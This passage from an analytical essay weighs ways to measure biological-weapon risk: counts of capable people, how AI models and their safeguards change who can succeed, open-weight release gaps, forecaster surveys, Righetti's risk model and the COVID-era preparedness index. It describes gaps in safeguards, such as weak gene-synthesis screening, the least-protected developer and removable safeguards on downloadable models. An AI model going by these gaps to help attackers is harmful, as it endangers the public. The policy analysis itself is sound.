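Many millions of people have science or engineering degrees, compared with Esvelt's 30,000 and Anthropic's hundreds of top specialists. Anthropic's higher threshold also changes what is worth counting. The number of top specialists limits how many teams can exist if each team needs one, but if a model can replace the specialist, the limit is the number of groups with the money, the ordinary scientists and the intent.

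A company's announcement that its model has reached the lower threshold is not enough reason to add every science graduate to the headcount. "Significantly help" and "meaningful" describe an improvement, and none of the three companies specifies how likely the helped person must be to succeed. If the chance of success rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, it would be ten times higher, but nearly everyone would still fail.

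The size of an improvement also depends on the starting point. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed starting point is sensible because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could miss a large rise made up of many small steps. But a fixed starting point doesn't show how much a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

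Two of the three companies changed their biological thresholds in 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Since a May 2026 revision, its higher threshold has covered any well-resourced team, and Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. This includes groups such as a wealthy cult, which a threshold written for governments would leave out.

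Google DeepMind added its lower level in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the earlier warning this level gives but objects that Google never explains how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. OpenAI's levels date from April 2025, and the company was still applying them in 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, though in cybersecurity rather than biology.

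The companies' announcements are hard to compare because their definitions are so different. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that its models had not reached a critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). By then, Anthropic had been applying its stronger protections for more than a year. The difference could mean that Google's models gave less help, or only that Google had set a higher threshold.

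### Would AI bring motive and ability together?

Amodei worries mainly about who joins the capable group. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two rarely occur in one person. Someone able to release a plague is probably disciplined, with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will raise the loner to the level of a trained virologist.

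Amodei quotes a warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics from the computer scientist Bill Joy's *Wired* article *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000). Joy expected these technologies to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because using them would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Amodei adds that AI could supply the knowledge and coach someone through the work for weeks or months.

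Joy's warning was at least premature, since more than 25 years later Amodei writes that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. Amodei also thinks Joy's remedy, giving up whole areas of technology, was too pessimistic. Fortune (2026) noted when Amodei's essay appeared in January that he had been warning about AI-assisted bioweapons for years.

Most people who have used biological agents had some training, which is a difficulty for Amodei's argument because it seems to suggest that motive and ability go together. He answers that when an attack is hard, those who succeed must be able, even if able people are less likely than others to want to attack. This is correct, but it also means that confirming his view would require data on everyone who wanted to attack, not just the record of those who succeeded.

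A trained virologist's skills may also not be enough for a successful attack. Seiichi Endo had that training and the backing of a rich cult, but he failed. Amodei mentions this case but wrongly calls Endo the cult's leader. If Endo is typical, giving a loner the same skills would produce many more failed attempts for each success than Amodei's description suggests.

To calculate how much the direction of the link matters, suppose that each of the 1,000 specialists has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, and that AI again raises the generalists' chance of success from 0.1% to 1%.

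| How often generalists try, compared with specialists | Successful attacks per year without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as often | 0.0011 | 0.0101 | 9.2 times |
| Equally often | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 5.5 times |
| A tenth as often | 0.00011 | 0.0002 | 1.8 times |

Amodei's view corresponds to the top row, where the people who want to cause harm lack skill. The bottom row would be right if training first gives people the idea of using biology. The same AI system, with the same effect on skill, increases the risk five times as much in the top row as in the bottom row.

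### Patience, planning and access

Even a willing person with good advice has to plan, keep going for months and obtain what the work requires. Amodei says the best objection to his argument is the gap between what a model makes possible and what people would do. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and few may have the patience for such long work. A disease might also infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies many violent people have.

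This objection is strong if these obstacles stop untrained people more often than trained ones. Suppose everyone is equally likely to start, but nine in ten generalists give up or cannot get materials, while every specialist carries on. AI then makes the risk only 1.8 times as high, as in the bottom row. If the obstacles stop nine in ten people in both groups, the risk is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but AI still makes it 5.5 times as high.

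There is little evidence on how many untrained people would persist. In the laboratory trial with novices, 128 of 153 participants attended nearly every session over eight weeks, so patience with slow laboratory work is not rare. But they were volunteers doing legal work, which makes their attendance a poor guide to how an isolated and angry person would behave.

Amodei considers these obstacles "very flimsy protection". He points out that the 9/11 hijackers spent a long time preparing, and that a wish to kill as many people as possible would lead someone to biology. The hijackers show that ideological attackers can be patient, but they belonged to an organisation with money and a choice of recruits, so they are better evidence about terrorist groups than about the loners who are central to his argument.

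Present motives are an unreliable guide to future attacks because the kinds of violence people choose change over time. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later took its place, with no change in technology to explain the switch. Killers seem to copy one another, so biological attacks could remain rare long after they become feasible, or become common soon after one first succeeds.

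Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, and expects a serious risk only when the odds are added up across millions of people over a few years. If a million people became newly capable, a rate of about one successful attack a year per 50 million capable people would be enough to give a 10% chance of an attack within five years. Nobody could detect or rule out a rate that low in advance, so the argument is hard to dismiss or to support with data. His remark that the motive "only has to materialize once" does not help to estimate the rate, because a single event could come next year or in 500 years.

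AI might also weaken the obstacles themselves. A system that keeps track of a plan and corrects mistakes reduces the patience and organisation a person needs. It has less effect on access to physical materials, which depends on the businesses that supply them.

### Laboratories that work for other people

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying customers. In a remotely operated laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines or local staff do the work. Automated laboratories use robots for most of the handling, and some serve only their owners. In each case, a person can get a result without doing the laboratory work, so the customer's practical skill matters less and the laboratory's checks on customers and orders matter more.

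A count meant to measure accident risk should include an automated laboratory like any other, according to the pathogens it holds and the hours of work it does with them. Its accident rate may differ, though, because staff mistakes caused most recorded incidents worldwide and a robot can't catch an infection. Robots can still leak or break down, and accident rates from laboratories staffed by people are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

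Counting laboratories or staff misses customers who might deliberately misuse a laboratory. Suppose 20 remote laboratories each have 30 employees and 500 customers (these numbers are invented). A laboratory count adds 20 and a staff count adds 600, but 10,000 people can send in work. Adding all 10,000 to the capable group would count too many, because most of these laboratories may accept only routine, harmless jobs. The useful number is how many customers could get dangerous work done unnoticed, which depends on the laboratories' checks.

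Full automation removes one of those checks, the employee who looks at an order and asks what it is for. The second half of OpenAI's Critical level covers this situation, in which a model connected to equipment makes a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI says it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A count of skilled people would be almost irrelevant to this danger, since nobody in the process would need any skill. The group to count would be everyone who could give such a system instructions. However, an automated laboratory can record every instruction it receives, which makes it easier to audit than an ordinary bench if its owner chooses to check.

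### Companies that decide who gets help

Gene synthesis providers and AI developers can raise an outsider's chance of success without handling a pathogen, so they should be counted as places where someone could get help but not as places where an accident could happen.

If each gene synthesis company independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, someone who tries ten companies has a 65% chance of finding at least one that accepts. Companies would lower that chance by sharing their refusals with each other. Real screening may be much weaker than 90%. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. If screening is that weak, adding a thirty-ninth provider would hardly raise the risk, while better screening at the existing 38 could lower it a lot.

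AI developers have a similar role, because their safeguards determine how many of the generalists in the example get help. If safeguards stop 90% of the generalists from using AI for this purpose, 10,000 have a 1% chance and 90,000 stay at 0.1%. The effective count is then 100 + 100 + 90 = 290, instead of 1,100, even though the AI model is equally capable in both cases.

Anthropic's current protections include classifiers that block dangerous output, along with exemptions for trusted users. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promises to keep at least this level of protection whatever its competitors do. Amodei says that no law requires other companies to do the same. In some Anthropic models the classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running the model, and he fears that rivals will drop theirs to save money.

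An average across developers would hide the one with the weakest safeguards. If nine developers blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a tenth blocked none, the average would be 89%, but anyone willing to try all ten would get help. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it judges a release. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, Google's own model probably adds little risk. That is accurate for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others and all of them could drift towards the weakest safeguards.

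The exemptions create a new group of people with authorised access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics, and Axios reports that Google is widening access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations. These users resemble the 8,902 people approved to handle listed agents in the United States. A count of them would be easy to compile, and would give some indication of insider risk if the companies also disclosed how they vet people and what the exemptions allow.

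Developers' own employees are insiders as well. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its biological safeguards have to withstand, partly because relatively few employees could steal a model. This headcount argument is not very convincing, because a single thief who published the model would give everyone unguarded access. The number of possible thieves is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Anthropic also argued, more convincingly, that large numbers of people are more likely to get around a model's safeguards through a general flaw in them than through a theft. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added protection against insiders to the security it recommends for models at its critical biological level.

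### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and the developer cannot block their requests, cut off their access or recall their copy. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove the model's safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka took the model's score on a general index of AI ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American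 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had been roughly two to six months behind at release.

General benchmarks do not measure biological skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, but it might not match Anthropic's 5.1 generation on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer can make a model worse at virology than its general score suggests by leaving biological material out of the training data, or might make it better by training it specially for biology. The delay for dangerous biological help could therefore be shorter or longer than three months, and only biological tests of the open-weight models would show which.

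Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delay would be longer if it were measured from the day a developer first had the ability. The public release date is better for counting capable people, because outsiders get no help from a model they can't use.

If an open-weight model raised the generalists' chance to 1%, the effective count in the example would rise from 290 back towards 1,100, however good the safeguards on closed models were. It might not reach 1,100, because large models need expensive hardware and some users would have to rent it from companies with their own rules. The safeguards would still have kept the count down in the months before the open-weight model was released. How much that delay reduces risk depends on what else happens in those months, such as whether gene synthesis companies start to refuse more of the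 dangerous orders they receive.

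## Whether other measures do better than counts

Calculating an effective count requires a success probability for every group, and turning that count into a risk also requires an attempt rate. Some researchers estimate the risk directly by polling forecasters, building a model or extrapolating from past deaths. To compare these estimates fairly with headcounts, we can ask of each measure whether other people can check it, whether it responds when policy changes the danger, and whether it predicts anything.

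A count of doctorates is easy to check against graduation records. But it wouldn't change if every gene synthesis company started screening its orders, and nobody has shown that it predicts attacks.

### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the institute's 2025 survey, the largest of expert views on how AI could help people use biological weapons. The respondents were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities.

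The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. The institute polled a different panel later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, and its median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The later question was slightly broader, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, the result suggests that people find a capability more alarming when they imagine it in advance than once it exists.

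The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 1.5% for a high score on a written test. Medians from separate questions can be noisy, but anyone who multiplied the number of capable people by an attempt rate would be unlikely to rank the risks this way.

With safeguards, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase. The lower figure assumes that the law requires developers to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and requires gene synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Neither requirement was in force across the major economies in 2026, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the present risk.

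The later panel also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, which gave the institute a rare opportunity to check its forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the 77 respondents' predictions with the results. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The virologists were the least accurate group even though they knew the work best, but there were only 17 of them and chance could explain the gap.

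Forecasters expected AI to reach its test scores years later than it did, and they overestimated what novices would do with AI in a laboratory. Neither error shows that the 0.3% estimate is wrong, and ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to tell whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

The median also doesn't show how widely the later panel disagreed. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. But respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of this convergence may be conformity.

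One answer indirectly indicates how much of the risk the forecasters attributed to novices. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If only the novices' chance of success changed, rising fivefold, they must have accounted for about a third of the original risk, because multiplying a third of the total by five and leaving the rest alone gives roughly 2.3 times the total. The other two thirds would come from trained people and from accidents, which the question included.

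### Turning test results into a risk estimate

Readers can see how Luca Righetti's six-parameter model from GovAI reaches its result, which they can't do with a poll. The model covers attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It starts with the number of people who have enough money to try: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

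Righetti multiplies the size of each group by its chance of succeeding in a laboratory and its chance of not being stopped. This gives an effective count of about 89,000 people, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. The calculation also includes an attempt rate, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the average number of deaths.

The model then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of the science graduates to make a virus and also helped attackers to plan. The effective count rises about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates group by group shows why. (The totals differ somewhat from the published ones, which come from simulations.)

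| Group | Effective count today | With AI | Share of risk today | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 74% | 21% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 570,000 | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 6% | 18% |

People with doctorates make up about a sixth of today's effective count but account for three quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as the science graduates and 30 times as likely as the others. Most of the people AI adds to the count therefore add less risk per person. Righetti also doubles the attempt rates of the two less trained groups, on the assumption that more people would try if the work were easier. Without that doubling, the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

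These attempt rates are the weakest part of the model. Righetti estimates from past cases that there is one attempt a year per 100 million science graduates. A comparison with plots against American presidents gives one per 10 million. Some surveyed forecasters gave rates so high that Righetti suspects they misread the question. The final figure for people with doctorates is 0.3 per million, with a hundredfold range from 0.03 to 3. The range for the number of such people is tenfold.

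Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. One was Kathleen Vogel, who has long criticised threat assessments for neglecting tacit knowledge. The median reviewer's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's result. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates first, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. The median reviewers' uncertainty spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

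In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use a similar calculation to set a common danger threshold for AI developers. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year. For biology, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Righetti's model is still useful for finding which assumption matters most, but a regulator would struggle to defend a legal limit that depended on it.

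### Three estimates of one risk

In their 2017 article, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate a more extreme risk, human extinction from biological weapons, and compared the results.

The simplest alternative to counts is an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Nobody had tested how well the participants' probabilities matched reality, and people worried about extinction may have been more likely to attend.

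Millett and Snyder-Beattie base another estimate on Gryphon's figures for research accidents, scaled up to cover the world. They double these figures to include deliberate misuse, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

The remaining approach is to extrapolate from past terrorism and war. Deaths in both roughly follow a power law, in which events become less likely by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, so about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

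| Approach | Chance of extinction in about a century |
|---|---|
| Conference survey | 2% |
| Extrapolation from terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from a guess about how often a research pandemic would lead to extinction. If it were one time in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the upper estimate in the bottom row would be 0.8%, not far from the survey's 2%. The extrapolation is weak for a different reason, because it extends a curve from attacks with thousands of casualties at most to one with billions of deaths. It also assumes that future attackers will have the same abilities as past ones, which people who count capable people dispute.

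An estimate this uncertain can still help with a decision if every value in the range leads to the same choice. Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that reducing extinction risk saves life-years at least 100 times more cheaply than preventing smaller biological attacks, whichever estimate they use. But this result depends heavily on how they value people not yet born. When they discount future lives by 5% a year, reducing extinction risk costs $330,000 to $16 million per life-year under the research-based estimate, well above the $100,000 they treat as reasonable for health spending in rich countries.

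### Headcounts and the alternatives on the same tests

| Measure | Can others check it? | Does it respond to policy? | Does it predict anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of doctorates | Yes | Only to changes in training | Nobody has shown that it predicts attacks |
| Lab-years and an accident rate | Partly, because laboratories under-report | To closures at once, to safer practice only through new accident data | Infections, if the records improve |
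| Panel forecasts | Only the short-term ones | Yes, if the panel knows about the policy | Poorly so far, on AI scores and the novice trial |
| Righetti's model | The headcounts, but hardly the attempt rates | Yes, through the chances of success | Not yet known |
| Extrapolation from past deaths | Yes, for small attacks | Only after the number of attacks changes | Not known for catastrophes |

The alternatives mostly reflect changes in policy better than headcounts do. Compulsory screening, for example, would lower one number in Righetti's model, and anyone who disagreed about its effect could enter a different number.

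None of the alternatives has predicted a catastrophe, and most contain the same uncertain quantities as the headcount argument. Righetti's model multiplies headcounts by attempt rates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie scale up by the amount of research, which is a rough count of facilities, or take the number of attacks from history, which combines the number of capable people with their attempt rate. A forecaster who answers "0.3%" has to make some judgement about both the number of capable people and their attempt rate, but nobody else can see that judgement. The main advantage of Righetti's model is that readers can see where the guesses are. If they doubt the attempt rate, they can change it by a factor of ten and the risk will change by the same factor, but that doesn't tell them which value is right.

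### Trained people and laboratories also protect

All these methods treat capable people as a source of danger. But virologists also identify new diseases, design tests and develop vaccines, and many BSL-3 laboratories exist to diagnose tuberculosis. A rise in either count could therefore mean more danger, more protection or both.

By a rough calculation, having more trained people could do more good than harm even if they prevented only a small share of pandemic deaths. Righetti's central estimate, without further help from AI, is 2,000 expected deaths a year from attacks by individuals and very small groups. If 10% more trained people meant 10% more of this risk, they would add about 200 deaths a year. Righetti puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 20 million over three years. If a natural pandemic that bad came once every 40 years (an invented frequency), it would average 500,000 deaths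 a year. The extra people would need to prevent 0.04% of those deaths to offset the added risk, or 0.7% at the top of Righetti's range, 35,000 deaths a year from attacks.

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous influenza viruses are much harder to justify this way. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was 2,000 expected deaths per lab-year, so ten such laboratories would have to prevent 4% of pandemic deaths to offset the deaths they would be expected to cause. At their highest estimate, 1.4 million, the ten would cause more expected deaths than natural pandemics do in this example. The balance depends on what people and laboratories work on, which a plain count doesn't record.

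It is also unclear how much protection extra capacity provides. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much American health security spending, almost $13 billion in 2017, had reduced the risk. They assumed that bringing the world's health systems up to minimum standards would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20%, based on a World Bank estimate for pandemics in general.

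### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested whether prepared countries do better. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

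In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores and either their speed of detection or their deaths. Other early studies found that countries with higher scores had more deaths per head. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* says that most published attempts to assess the index found that it failed its first real test.

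In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) thinks these judgements came too soon. He followed 20 European countries through the pandemic and calculated the correlation between their scores and their COVID-19 deaths per head. A positive correlation means that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths per head.

| Date | Correlation |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
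| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The virus reached countries at different times and with different force. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in the group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Vietnam, which several early studies praised despite its modest score of 49.1, went from a few cases a day to more than 13,000 a day by September 2021.

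Goldschmidt's correction is convincing about timing, but it doesn't establish that preparedness saved lives. By July 2021 the index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess mortality, which compares total deaths with the number expected in normal years and so depends less on testing. National income per head had a correlation of −0.71, and 20 countries are too few to distinguish the two correlations. Preparedness may have helped, but the lower mortality could also reflect rich countries' healthier populations, better hospitals and earlier access to vaccines.

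Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two preparedness indices with deaths in the American states between March and December 2020. Better-prepared states reported more COVID-19 deaths in the first part of that period, but one of the indices was associated with lower excess mortality in the second part. The study's data end at the point where Goldschmidt found no correlation in Europe, so the results for the states might also have been different a year later.

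Political decisions complicate all of these comparisons. Goldschmidt argues that a preparedness score can predict deaths only if someone can also forecast how governments will use their capacity, and he thinks forecasting that is close to hopeless.

The index is also an indirect test of the protective value of trained people, because it scores whole systems. National comparisons are especially misleading for vaccines, because a few countries develop them and many use them. A country with hardly any virologists can benefit from the work of virologists elsewhere, and comparing death rates between countries would miss most of that benefit, even if it were very large. Similarly, an accident in one country can kill people in countries that have no high-containment laboratories.

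### Data that could separate harm from protection

To get better evidence, researchers would first need to record what each person or laboratory does. If they counted diagnosis, vaccine development and experiments on dangerous viruses separately, they could compare the benefits and accidents of each kind of work. For each laboratory, they would need the hours worked with each pathogen, the number of infections and releases, and the number of outbreaks it helped detect.

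New laboratories and training programmes open in different places at different times, which makes them useful for comparison. Researchers could measure how long health authorities took to identify outbreaks before and after an opening, and compare the change with that in similar places where none opened. To compare deaths, they should use excess mortality and allow for age, income and the date the disease arrived.

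The benefits would be much easier to measure than the accidents. Suppose a new laboratory cuts the average time to identify an outbreak from 30 days to 20, and individual times typically vary by about 20 days either way. A study would need about 64 outbreaks with such a laboratory and 64 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the infection rate from 0.2% to 0.4% per lab-year, it would need about 12,000 lab-years in each group. The American register behind Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would take about 40 years to record enough lab-years for one group.

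Deliberate attacks are too rare for a similar study. Researchers could learn more from the work histories of people who attempted attacks, including whether they gained their skills and materials through jobs meant to protect the public. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters in 2001, the attacker worked at an institute for defense against biological weapons.
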